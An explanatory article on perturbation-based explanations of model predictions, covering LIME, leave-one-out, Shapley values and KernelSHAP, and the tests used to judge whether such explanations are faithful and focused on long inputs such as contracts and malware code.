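# Faithfulness and focus of perturbation-based explanations for long sequences

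## Explaining one prediction by removing parts of the input

A perturbation-based method explains a single output of a machine-learning model by altering the input and recording how the output changes. An analyst removes some parts of the input, runs the model again, repeats this with other parts, and uses the results to calculate a score for each part. In *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021) class such methods as local, because they concern one decision rather than the model's general behaviour, and as post hoc, because the analyst applies them to a trained model.

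Suppose a classifier reads an Android app as a long list of instructions and labels it malware. *N-opcode Analysis for Android Malware Classification and Categorization* (2016) describes classifiers of this sort, which learn from short runs of opcodes (the operation names in an app's disassembled bytecode), so no expert has to list suspicious features beforehand. Before blocking the app, a security analyst wants to know which instructions produced the label. Precision matters more here than it does for pictures. Guo, Mu and colleagues point out in *LEMNA* (2018) that a highlight with ragged edges still shows why a classifier called a photograph an orange, but a single wrongly highlighted byte of code can seriously mislead the reader.

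The other case comes from *Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). A user gives a language model a 6,000-word contract and asks which state's or country's law governs it. A lawyer checking the answer wants the exact words that led to it. The paper's explanation for this example puts its weight on "Governing", "Law" and "Illinois".

Both readers need an explanation that is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the model's output depends on. They also need it to be focused, meaning that it concentrates its weight on a few positions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) noted in *Why Should I Trust You?* that nobody can be expected to understand a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if they can inspect every score.

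### Positions, masks and replacement values

A position is one element of the input sequence that the analyst can remove on its own, such as a token, a byte or an instruction. A mask is a list of ones and zeros with one entry per position, where 1 means "keep" and 0 means "remove". For a five-word sentence, the mask (1, 1, 0, 1, 1) removes the third word. The altered input is called a perturbation, and the model being explained is called the target model.

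Most models accept only complete inputs, so removing an element means either closing the gap or filling it with something else. The simplest option is deletion, which closes the gap and moves every later element one position earlier. This usually does little harm in prose, but in machine code it can change where a jump lands. Analysts may therefore prefer to preserve the layout by overwriting an instruction with a no-op, which the processor executes without effect. Text classifiers often have a special token for unknown or hidden words that can replace the removed word; *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) uses the unknown-word token this way.

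In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found 26 explanation methods that work by removing features, and catalogued what each method puts in their place. Some set the feature to zero, and some set it to a default value, such as grey for a pixel. Others draw replacements from real data and average the output over many draws, which requires extra runs of the model. A few blur the removed region of an image, but Covert and colleagues object that a large object remains visible through the blur, so the method has not fully removed it.

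The choice of replacement value affects the scores. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Explainability for Large Language Models* that perturbed inputs tend to fall outside the model's training data, and that there is no settled criterion for choosing the replacement value. A contract with half its words missing is unlike the contracts the model was trained on, so if the output drops, the cause may be the loss of a decisive word or just the strangeness of the text. One solution is to train the target model with randomly missing inputs, so that it learns to treat the replacement value as a sign of absence, but an outside analyst can't retrain somebody else's model.

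### LIME, step by step

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the best-known method in this family. LIME fits a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the target model on perturbed versions of one input, and uses the surrogate's coefficients as the explanation.

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the standard LIME software perturbs a text. For each perturbation, the software draws the number of distinct words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then picks that many words at random. It removes every copy of a chosen word, so each distinct word gets a single score. If "law" occurs forty times in a contract, one score covers all forty occurrences. An analyst who wants to locate a clause has to give each occurrence its own entry in the mask.

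The software then runs the target model on every perturbation and records the output, normally the probability of the class in question. Perturbations close to the original count for more in the fit. For a mask that removes $s$ of $n$ words, the closeness weight is

$$\pi(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-s/n}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

with a bandwidth $\nu$ of 0.25 by default. Finally LIME chooses the coefficients $b_0,\dots,b_n$ that minimise the weighted squared error over the $m$ sampled masks,

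$$\sum_{k=1}^{m}\pi(z_k)\Big(f(x_{z_k})-b_0-\sum_{i=1}^{n}b_i z_{k,i}\Big)^2,$$

where $f(x_{z_k})$ is the target model's output on the $k$-th perturbation and $z_{k,i}$ is 1 if that perturbation keeps word $i$. In the original version at most $K$ words may have a coefficient other than zero. Ribeiro and colleagues pick those $K$ words with the Lasso, a regression that drives small coefficients to zero, and then refit by least squares. Each coefficient $b_i$ is the weight of word $i$. The resulting list is short because the user asked for $K$ words, whatever number of words the target model's output really depends on.

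An invented example is small enough to work by hand. The text is "Illinois law governs this agreement", and the output is the probability that a model answers "Illinois" when someone asks for the governing law. Let this probability be 0.9 if the text contains both "Illinois" and "governs", 0.5 if it contains "Illinois" without "governs", and 0.1 if "Illinois" is missing. The other three words have no effect. LIME draws six masks:

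| Words removed | Output | Closeness weight |
|---|---|---|
| this | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| law, agreement | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| governs | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| Illinois | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| Illinois, this | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| Illinois, governs | 0.1 | 0.67 |

With $K=2$ the Lasso step keeps "Illinois" and "governs". Adding up the weights of masks that treat these two words alike leaves four terms to minimise, with $b_1$ for "Illinois" and $b_2$ for "governs":

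$$1.58(0.9-b_0-b_1-b_2)^2+0.91(0.5-b_0-b_1)^2+1.58(0.1-b_0-b_2)^2+0.67(0.1-b_0)^2$$

At the minimum the weighted errors sum to zero over all masks, over the masks that keep "Illinois", and over the masks that keep "governs". This forces the four weighted errors to have the same size $q$, with signs +, −, −, +. No sum of separate word effects can reproduce the extra rise that occurs only when both words are present, which is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4, so the errors have to absorb it:

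$$q\left(\tfrac{1}{1.58}+\tfrac{1}{0.91}+\tfrac{1}{1.58}+\tfrac{1}{0.67}\right)=0.4,\qquad q\approx 0.104.$$

Substituting back gives $b_0=-0.055$, $b_1=0.669$ and $b_2=0.220$. The explanation correctly ranks "Illinois" first and "governs" second, but its numbers are approximate. On the full text, the surrogate returns 0.834, while the target model returned 0.9.

Such a list can reveal that a real classifier is unfit for use on new text even though its held-out accuracy is high. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

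The method's explanations can depend heavily on the bandwidth, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to set it. In one of their experiments, the weight of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, so changing the bandwidth alone reversed the word's reported influence. Ribeiro and colleagues also conceded that a linear surrogate may fail where the target model is strongly non-linear even close to the input. Guo and colleagues built LEMNA, which fits a mixture of linear models, to address this problem.

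### Leave-one-out, Shapley values and KernelSHAP

An analyst can also skip the regression. Write $v(S)$ for the target model's output when the mask keeps only the positions in the set $S$, and $D$ for the set of all $n$ positions. The leave-one-out effect of position $i$ is the change in output when that position alone disappears from the full input:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i=v(D)-v(D\setminus\{i\}).$$

This method requires one run per position, plus one for the intact input. For the 6,000-word contract, that means 6,001 runs if every word is a position. In the five-word example, "Illinois" scores 0.8 and "governs" scores 0.4. These scores add up to 1.2, although the whole text raises the probability by only 0.8 over an empty one. The sum is larger because part of the effect depends on both words being present. Removing either word eliminates that part, so it is counted in both scores.

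The Shapley value avoids such double counting. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Imagine adding the positions to an empty input one at a time, in random order, and noting how far the output rises as each one arrives. The Shapley value of a position is its average rise over all orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

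In the example, "governs" adds 0.4 if "Illinois" is already there and nothing otherwise. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so its value is 0.2. "Illinois" adds 0.4 when it comes before "governs" and 0.8 when it comes after, which averages to 0.6. The two values sum to 0.8.

The trouble is cost. The formula runs over every subset of positions, and 30 positions already have more than a billion subsets. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, found a way to approximate Shapley values with LIME's own machinery. They proved that the weighted regression returns Shapley values if the analyst drops the limit on the number of words and replaces the closeness weight by

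$$\pi(z)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)},$$

where $|z|$ is the number of positions that the mask keeps. Lundberg and Lee call this the Shapley kernel, and the method KernelSHAP. For the full and the empty input the weight is infinite, which compels the surrogate to match the target model exactly on both.

The two weightings treat heavily cut texts very differently. With five words, LIME's closeness weight is 0.91 for a mask that removes one word and 0.09 for a mask that removes four. The Shapley kernel assigns 0.2 to each of these and 0.067 to masks that keep two or three words. Sparse texts thus have as much say as nearly complete ones. Covert and colleagues showed that leave-one-out fits into the same scheme: if only the full input and the masks with a single removal receive any weight, the regression returns the leave-one-out effects. The three sets of scores in the example differ,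 then, because they draw on different masks:

| Word | Leave-one-out | LIME, six masks | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| governs | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| law, this, agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.20 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Lundberg and Lee argue for the Shapley column because no other additive scores satisfy two conditions at once. First, the surrogate must match the target model on the original input, which LIME's surrogate above failed to do (0.834 against 0.9). Second, if the target model changes so that a position contributes at least as much as before in every context, the position's weight must not fall. The methods they compare all meet a third condition, that absent features receive no weight. The choice of weighting matters because, as *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports, the Shapley kernel and LIME's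 kernel credit non-linear effects to different features.

The uniqueness proof holds only for a given replacement value, though, so using a mask token instead of deletion may produce different Shapley values. The averaging also relies on texts with nearly everything removed, where a model's output is hardest to interpret. The leave-one-out effect shows what would happen if one clause were removed from an otherwise complete contract, and double counting does not make that answer wrong. The rules can disagree far more than they do here when several positions depend on one another.

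In practice, KernelSHAP fits its regression to only a sample of the masks. The analyst can draw masks with probability proportional to the kernel, or draw them uniformly and weight them by the kernel; *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that both methods lead to the same regression problem. Lundberg and Lee report that KernelSHAP needs fewer runs of the target model than direct averaging over random orders for similar accuracy. It can still need many runs, which *FastSHAP* (2021) gives as a motive for training a separate model to predict Shapley values.

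### Queries or internals

Every method so far uses only the target model's input and the number it returns. Other methods also use the model's internals. Gradient methods compute the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_j$, the rate at which the output changes with a tiny change in the numbers that represent position $j$. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and works backwards through the network, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, until the whole score is distributed over the input. Both can score all positions in roughly one forward and one backward pass, while LIME needs thousands of runs. These methods have weaknesses, such as derivatives that fall to zero in saturated parts of a network, but the practical obstacle is that both require access to the model's architecture and parameters.

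Outside auditors often lack full access to a model's internals or training data. Guo and colleagues observe that security teams commonly work with pre-trained models whose architecture, parameters or training data they can't fully obtain. Liu and colleagues rule out methods that read a model's attention for closed-source language models for the same reason. These auditors can only send inputs and read outputs. LIME also needs real-valued outputs to fit. If a service returns only "malware" or "benign", the data won't show that a removal shifted the probability from 0.99 to 0.60, because the label stays the same.

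With query access, every explanation also takes time and often money, because the analyst must run the target model repeatedly. The call budget is the number of runs allowed for one explanation. Using 5,000 perturbations on a laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds, while a prediction of the Inception image network took about ten minutes. With a commercial language model, the analyst pays for nearly the whole contract again on each call. Mardaoui and Garreau also used the default of 5,000 perturbations, but on documents with a few dozen distinct words, where the samples far outnumber the unknown coefficients. Scoring a 6,000-word contract word by word at that default would involve more unknown coefficients than samples.

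## What faithfulness means and how it is tested

Regression software returns a weight for every word of the contract even when there are more coefficients than samples. Meaningless weights look much like good ones, so the analyst has to check separately whether the weights describe the model.

A faithful explanation correctly describes what the target model's output depends on. People easily confuse faithfulness with focus, plausibility and surrogate fit. An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what a person expects. A local surrogate fits well if it reproduces the target model's outputs on some set of perturbations. Invented cases show that each of these four properties can occur without the others.

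Suppose a malware classifier returns 0.9 for a file with 1,000 bytes of padding, and the output falls by 0.01 for each padding byte removed until it reaches 0.1. An explanation that assigns each padding byte its leave-one-out effect of 0.01 is faithful for single removals, but it spreads its weight equally over 1,000 bytes that no security analyst would expect to matter. It is also a bad surrogate, because it predicts that a mask removing half the padding will lower the output by 5, when the output can fall by only 0.8.

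An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. The newsgroup classifier, for example, relied on words from message headers. If it used only those words to classify a post, an explanation could still spread its weight over fifty religious terms in the body. Most readers would accept that explanation, but removing all fifty terms would not change the output.

The sentence "Illinois law governs this agreement" illustrates the other two cases. An explanation that puts all its weight on "this" is as focused as possible but wrong. In the second case, an analyst samples only two perturbations, the full text (output 0.9) and the empty text (output 0.1). A surrogate with an intercept of 0.1 and a weight of 0.16 on each of the five words fits both perfectly, but the analyst can't tell from these two samples which of the words matters.

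In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) leave plausibility out of their evaluation because it is subjective. They note that without large user studies, it is hard to say whether people understand a dense heat map better than a sparse one. Persuasive explanations can also do harm when they are wrong. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) cite a study in which incorrect explanations could persuade physicians to make an incorrect diagnosis.

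### A definition in two parts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes "correctly describes" precise by defining faithfulness relative to a stated family of interventions, such as "replace any one token with the mask token", and a tolerance $\xi$. The definition has two conditions.

The first is agreement: the scores must predict what an intervention does to the output before anyone carries it out. If $\Delta$ is the observed change and $\hat\Delta$ the change implied by the scores alone, then every intervention in the family must satisfy

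$$|\Delta-\hat\Delta|\le\xi .$$

The three explanations of the Illinois sentence show how much faithfulness depends on the family. The table gives the fall in output that each explanation predicts, which is the sum of the weights of the removed words.

| Scores | Remove "Illinois" | Remove "governs" | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| LIME, six masks | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
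| Shapley value | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Observed fall | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

If the family contains only single removals, the leave-one-out effects agree perfectly. Once it includes removing both words, their prediction for that joint removal is off by 0.4, while LIME is never off by more than 0.18 and the Shapley values are never off by more than 0.2. Any list of additive scores must miss at least one of the three predictions by at least 0.133, because the two single falls add up to 0.4 more than the joint fall and that discrepancy has to be spread across the three predictions. An analyst who calls an explanation faithful should therefore specify which removals the claim covers.

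The second condition, validity, requires that the model encountered similarly altered inputs in training or was explicitly trained to handle them. Otherwise, Madsen and colleagues argue, the output after a token is removed reflects how the model responds to unfamiliar inputs and gives the analyst little information about that token. By this standard, LIME, SHAP and leave-one-out usually fail on ordinary models, even when their scores match the observed changes. The team built a language model, Steerling-8B, to meet the standard. Its training replaces random tokens with a mask token and teaches the model to reconstruct them, so inputs with missing tokens are familiar to it.

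Validity is a demanding condition, and it was proposed alongside a model designed to meet it. An outside auditor who can only send queries cannot establish it, because the developer keeps the training procedure secret. However, anyone who can send enough queries can check agreement, and most of the usual tests measure some version of it.

### Removing the top positions

In a deletion test, the analyst removes the highest-scored positions and measures how far the output falls. A large fall is evidence that those positions mattered. The usual summary is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, which is also how Liu and colleagues evaluate Focus-LIME. The analyst removes positions one at a time in some order $r_1,\dots,r_n$, without putting any back, and averages the fall over all steps:

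$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[f(x)-f\big(x_{\setminus\{r_1,\dots,r_i\}}\big)\Big].$$

Edin and colleagues remove positions one at a time, starting with the highest-scored, and call the average drop in output comprehensiveness. Higher is better. For a model that adds up four inputs with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, the correct order removes the fourth input, then the second, the first and the third. The cumulative drops in output are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75.

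AOPC depends only on the order of the scores. All three explanations of the Illinois sentence rank "Illinois" first, so all three receive 0.8. An explanation that ranked "Illinois" first and "governs" last would also receive 0.8, because removing "Illinois" already brings the output to its minimum.

Averaging over every step also makes AOPC less sensitive to differences between explanations of long inputs. Suppose an input has 10,000 positions, of which ten are decisive and contribute 0.08 each. One explanation ranks these ten at the top, while another ranks ninety irrelevant positions above them. Over all 10,000 steps, the good explanation has an AOPC of 0.7996 and the bad one 0.7924. The scores are close because both explanations have removed all the decisive positions by step 100, and the remaining 9,900 steps contribute equally to both averages. The calculation also needs 10,000 runs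 of the target model.

Stopping after ten removals avoids both problems and gives averages of 0.44 and 0. This test suits a reader who will look at only ten positions, but it needs a better comparison than random removal. Ten positions drawn at random from 10,000 include at least one of the decisive ten in only about 1% of draws, so almost any explanation with some merit will beat random removal.

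Like LIME, the deletion test loses a good deal when only a label is available. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, set out a version of the test, Fid⁺, that records only whether the classifier still returns the correct label:

$$\mathrm{Fid}^+=\frac1{|T|}\sum_{(x,y)\in T}\Big[\mathbb 1\big(y=f(x)\big)-\mathbb 1\big(y=f(x_{\text{without top}})\big)\Big],$$

where $T$ is the set of test inputs and the indicator $\mathbb 1$ is 1 when its condition holds. When only ten of 10,000 positions disappear, the label may well stay the same, and Fid⁺ then records nothing.

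### Keeping only the top positions

Sufficiency turns the deletion test round. In the simplest version, the analyst keeps the $k$ highest-scored positions, removes everything else and measures the loss:

$$\mathrm{Suff}_k=f(x)-f\big(x_{\text{top }k\text{ only}}\big).$$

Zheng and colleagues' Fid⁻ is the corresponding test for labels. Edin and colleagues instead calculate an AOPC by perturbing the lowest-scored positions first. Lower scores are better in every version. These tests detect the error that comprehensiveness missed. In the Illinois sentence, "Illinois" alone gives an output of 0.5, a loss of 0.4, and the loss falls to zero only when "governs" is added. The averaged score is 0.24 for an explanation that ranks the two words correctly and 0.48 for one that ranks "governs" last.

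On a long input, the two tests change the text by very different amounts. Removing ten positions out of 10,000 leaves 99.9% of the text intact, while keeping only those ten leaves a document that is almost entirely blank. If the output changes sharply in the second test, the analyst can't tell whether the explanation missed something or the model doesn't work reliably on ten isolated words.

Zhao and Shan proposed a gentler version in 2024. In their soft test, each word survives with a probability equal to its weight (scaled to lie between 0 and 1), so high-scored words usually stay and low-scored ones usually go. If $\Delta_{x'}$ is the distance between the model's output distributions on the original and the thinned text, and $\Delta_0$ the same distance for a blank input, then

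$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_0-\Delta_{x'})}{\Delta_0}.$$

A companion score, Soft-NC, reverses the probabilities so that high-scored words usually go.

Huang and Chan found that the soft tests reward methods for giving high weights to everything. On film reviews with a Llama model, random weights scored higher than six established methods because they left more of the review in place. The random weights kept 80 words on average and achieved a Soft-NS of 0.132, while the established methods kept between 8 and 21 words and scored at most 0.089.

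Their correction raises every weight to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each explanation so that all explanations keep the same expected share $\pi$ of the words:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi .$$

With this control, random weights had the worst average on the sufficiency test for both language models, but on the companion test they did better than two or three of the eight real methods, depending on the model. In the sentiment example for which the study shows full curves, most methods did better than random weights only when at least half of the words were kept. Huang and Chan can't say whether this is because the models need context or because the methods rank their top words in the wrong order.

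The smallest share in their experiments is 5%, which would mean keeping 500 positions in an input of 10,000. A list of ten positions would be a share of 0.1%, far below the range in which the methods could be told apart from chance. The soft tests also require setting the vectors that represent words to zero inside the model, so an auditor who can only send text cannot run these tests.

### Predicting masks that the surrogate has not seen

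A surrogate makes a prediction for every possible mask, so the analyst can check it on masks that played no part in the fit. A common measure is the share of variance explained. If $g(z)$ is the surrogate's prediction for mask $z$ and $\bar f$ is the target model's average output over the held-out masks,

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_k\big(f(x_{z_k})-g(z_k)\big)^2}{\sum_k\big(f(x_{z_k})-\bar f\,\big)^2}.$$

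The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, compares only the order. It is the Spearman rank correlation $\rho$ between the target model's outputs on the held-out masks and the surrogate's predictions for them:

$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big(f(x_{z_1}),\dots,f(x_{z_m})\big),\ \big(g(z_1),\dots,g(z_m)\big)\Big).$$

Four masks matter for the Illinois sentence, those that keep both words, only the first, only the second, or neither. On these, LIME's surrogate has an $R^2$ of 0.90 and the Shapley values 0.82. The leave-one-out effects, set to match the output on the full text, have an $R^2$ of only 0.64, although they are the only scores that predict single removals exactly. LDS is 0.95 for all three because they put the masks in the same order. A surrogate on the wrong scale can still have a high LDS. This is an advantage when an analyst only needs to rank positions, but it also means that a high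 LDS can't support a claim about how far the output will fall.

Both measures depend on how the analyst draws the held-out masks. Suppose each mask keeps a random half of 10,000 positions, and the decision depends on ten joint positions, which have an effect only when all ten are present. A mask has a 1 in 1,024 chance of keeping all ten, so the effect will probably appear in at most one of 500 held-out masks. A surrogate with every weight at zero would then have almost no error, and LDS would be measuring how well the surrogate ranks noise. Ten redundant positions, any one of which suffices for the decision, cause the opposite problem, because hardly any mask removes all ten.

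Even without such dependencies, good predictions for contracts missing half their words don't guarantee good predictions for a contract missing only ten. An analyst who cares about such small deletions should include masks that make them in the held-out set. Some of these masks should remove deliberately chosen words, because ten words picked at random will nearly always miss the decisive positions.

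In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a surrogate on a language model's ordinary prompts and responses, and a second network that uses the surrogate to select influential prompt sentences. They evaluate fit, meaning how well the surrogate models the relation between prompts and responses, separately from faithfulness, meaning whether the selected sentences are the right ones. A surrogate trained on whole prompts may fail on partly masked ones, so the training procedure can also send masked prompts to the target model at intervals and update the surrogate with the replies.

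### Planted evidence

The analyst can also create an input in which the location of the evidence is known. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, an experimenter inserts a statement into a long, unrelated text and asks the model a question that the statement answers. A good explanation should point to it. If $P$ is the set of planted positions and $E_k$ the explanation's top $k$,

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|E_k\cap P|}{|P|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|E_k\cap P|}{k}.$$

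*TracLLM* (2025), which presents a method for tracing a language model's output to passages in a long context, includes a test of this kind. The experimenters set the context length to 10,000, inserted one or three statements, and kept only cases where a Llama model gave the right answer. The method then had to pick the five 100-word passages that contributed most. With a single planted passage, precision can't exceed 0.2 even if the method finds it every time. Recall has a similar limit when the positions are words, since the top ten can include at most half of a planted 20-word statement.

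Tests with planted evidence avoid the averaging problem of AOPC and work at any length, but they can be too easy. *Beyond the Needle's Illusion* (2026) argues that the planted evidence, or needle, is nearly unique in a mass of irrelevant text, so the test rarely involves ambiguous or competing evidence. The paper is about whether models can find evidence, but the objection also applies to explanations. An explanation method might locate the one sentence about governing law in a collection of essays and still fail in a contract that mentions five jurisdictions.

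A more basic weakness is that the experimenter knows where the evidence is, but not what the model used. Zheng and colleagues raise the same problem with datasets in which people have marked the correct explanation, because the marks reflect human understanding and the model may base its decision on something else. If removing the planted statement doesn't change the model's answer, the test measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

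Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, instead scatter the distractor "Unrelated sentence." through arithmetic problems and treat the $G$ original sentences as the ground truth. Their measure, attribution coverage, is the fraction of original sentences whose share of the total weight lies between $0.5/G$ and $1.5/G$. In a problem with four original sentences, each must hold between 12.5% and 37.5% of the weight to count. If the model's answer depended on only one of the four, a perfectly faithful explanation would put all its weight there and receive a coverage of zero. Using this measure therefore means assuming that every original sentence matters about equally, which is reasonable for short arithmetic problems but doubtful for a contract, where one clause may decide the answer.

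### Inputs unlike the training data

The deletion test, the sufficiency test and the held-out fit all run the target model on damaged inputs. Hooker and colleagues objected in 2019 that such inputs are unlike the training data. A model can behave differently on masked inputs than on ordinary ones, and a worthless explanation can score well. Zheng and colleagues report that the plain fidelity test sometimes ranks random explanations above ones that match the known truth.

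Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR (remove and retrain), which removes the positions an explanation ranks highest from the training data, trains a new model on the modified data and measures that model's accuracy. Because the new model is trained on data with gaps, a loss of accuracy should reflect a loss of information. But the location of the gaps can also reveal the class. If an explanation tends to select the start of malicious files and the end of harmless ones, the retrained model can classify files by where the gap is. ROAR also requires a new model for every explanation method tested, and its results describe the retrained models, which may rely on different positions from the original model.

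Zheng and colleagues propose F-Fidelity, a fix that requires less computation. They fine-tune the model once on inputs with random gaps covering up to a fraction $\beta$ of the positions, chosen without using any explanation. During the test they remove a random portion of the top-scored positions, and never more than $\beta n$ in total. To evaluate the tests, they added increasing amounts of noise to good explanations, so that they knew the correct ranking in advance. They then measured how well each test recovered that ranking, with −1 for a perfect ranking and +1 for an exactly reversed one. For one explanation method on small photographs (the CIFAR-100 collection), the plain test scored +0.81 and ROAR +0.99, so both tended to rank noisier explanations higher. F-Fidelity scored −0.60. When the tests removed low-scored positions instead, a perfect ranking scored +1. In that setting, on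 sensor data for detecting mechanical faults, the plain test scored 0.22, ROAR 0.36 and F-Fidelity 0.86. On short film-review sentences, the plain test recovered the ranking perfectly, so F-Fidelity could not improve on it. How much harm unfamiliar inputs do evidently varies with the data and the method.

In a sequence of 10,000 positions, setting $\beta$ to 0.1 limits removals to 1,000. The analyst can remove the top ten positions but cannot keep only those ten, because that would mean removing the other 9,990. Instead, the analyst can test whether the output survives the loss of a random tenth of the lower-ranked positions, which is a much weaker finding than that the top ten suffice.

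Zheng and colleagues also prove that their score can be used to find how many positions matter. The proof assumes that positions fall into tiers of equal influence and that the explanation ranks them by Shapley value. If the analyst removes a fraction $\alpha$ of the top $s$ positions, the score rises until $s$ reaches the size of the top tier. The score is guaranteed to fall only once $s$ exceeds the larger of that size and $(\beta/\alpha)n$. With $\beta=0.1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $n=10{,}000$ positions, a top tier of ten gives a threshold of 2,000, so the guaranteed decline starts far too late to identify that tier.

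Another reply to the objection that perturbed inputs are unfamiliar to the model is to replace removed tokens with the mask token, which models such as BERT were trained with. Hase, Xie and Bansal recommended this in 2021, and Edin and colleagues follow their recommendation. Edin and colleagues also distinguish unfamiliarity from the complaint that masked text looks like nonsense to people, which they say should not affect a test of faithfulness. The objection is much weaker when an analyst removes ten words from a long contract, since a contract with a few words missing is not so unusual. It remains strong for sufficiency tests and for surrogates fitted to half-empty inputs.

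### Tests that resemble the method

A deletion test is itself a way of scoring positions, so it may measure how closely an explanation method resembles the test. Edin and colleagues list this among the standard criticisms. For example, the first step of a comprehensiveness curve records how much the output falls when the top-ranked position is removed, which is that position's leave-one-out effect. If leave-one-out and the test use the same replacement value, the leave-one-out ranking must achieve the best possible first step, regardless of how good other explanations are.

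Walker and Ewetz tested a perturbation method that replaces each sentence with end-of-sequence tokens and records how much the probability of the response falls. Their deletion test replaces sentences with the same tokens. On the arithmetic problems with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, the perturbation method scored slightly better on the deletion test (0.195 against 0.204, where lower is better) than integrated gradients, which adds up derivatives along a path from a blank input to the real one. It scored far worse on attribution coverage (0.230 against 0.582, where higher is better).

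This reversal fits the suspicion but doesn't confirm it, because attribution coverage favours methods that spread their weight evenly, and the blank input for integrated gradients also consists of end-of-sequence tokens. A fairer comparison would run the deletion test with several replacement values, including some that none of the methods uses. If a method wins only with its own replacement value, its advantage comes from that value. This test is practical for long inputs if the analyst removes only the top ten, because each extra replacement value requires one more run per step.

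### Scores from different models

Comparing the AOPC scores of two malware classifiers can mislead about which has the more faithful explanations, because the best attainable score depends on the classifier. Edin and colleagues compare the four-input linear model with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 with another whose weights are 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both explanations are perfect, since a linear model's exact contributions are known, but their comprehensiveness scores are 0.75 and 0.90. The second model's explanation scores higher only because the model relies on fewer inputs.

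The highest possible comprehensiveness also depends on how the model combines its inputs. A model that returns $0.7(x_1\vee x_2)+0.3(x_3\vee x_4)$ needs only one input from each pair, and no ordering of the inputs scores above 0.6. Replacing each $\vee$ with $\wedge$ makes both inputs in a pair necessary and raises the best score to 0.925. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged around 0.3 for one real classifier and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first but poor for the second.

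Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any ordering of the positions can achieve for the given model and input, and rescale:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC}=\frac{\mathrm{AOPC}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}.$$

Both linear models then score 1. Across five datasets, normalisation often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations. It affected the ranking of explanation methods within one model much less, so an analyst choosing between LIME and KernelSHAP for a single classifier can usually skip it.

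Finding the exact limits means trying all $n!$ orderings. A beam search, which keeps only the $B$ most promising partial orderings at each step, needs about $Bn^2$ runs. With the small language model BERT and a beam of five, a 512-token text took roughly ten minutes. At 10,000 positions, the same beam would need 500 million runs, or more than two and a half days per text at the same speed per run. One of the five datasets needed a beam of 1,000.

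Normalisation also does not remove the dilution that affects long inputs. In the earlier example with ten decisive positions among 10,000, the explanation that ranked ninety irrelevant positions first has a normalised score of 0.991. Edin and colleagues, whose longest texts had 512 tokens, found that normalisation makes less difference on longer texts. They suspect the same cause, which is that most removals in longer texts have no effect.

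Models can also disagree about which words matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares how the same deletions affect different language models. The median agreement was 0.451 for whole sentences and 0.168 for single words. A word-level explanation that passes every test on one model may therefore be wrong for another.

### A fact stated twice

Suppose the contract names Illinois in its governing-law clause and again in a summary on the last page. The analyst removes the clause, and the answer stays the same. Any test that removes one location at a time will rate the clause as unimportant, even if the model used it to produce the original answer.

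Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often this happens in long documents with text, tables and charts. For each question, they located the passages or figures that establish the necessary fact, then masked either the one the benchmark lists as the source or all of them. They tested four models, each on questions that it had answered correctly and for which the input contained a copy of the fact. The models still answered 76% to 94% of the questions correctly when only the listed source was masked, but 20% to 53% when every known copy was. A single-location test would therefore have missed the answer's dependence on the fact in 41% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. Each model had only 25 to 32 such questions, so the percentages are rough, but the effect is large in all four.

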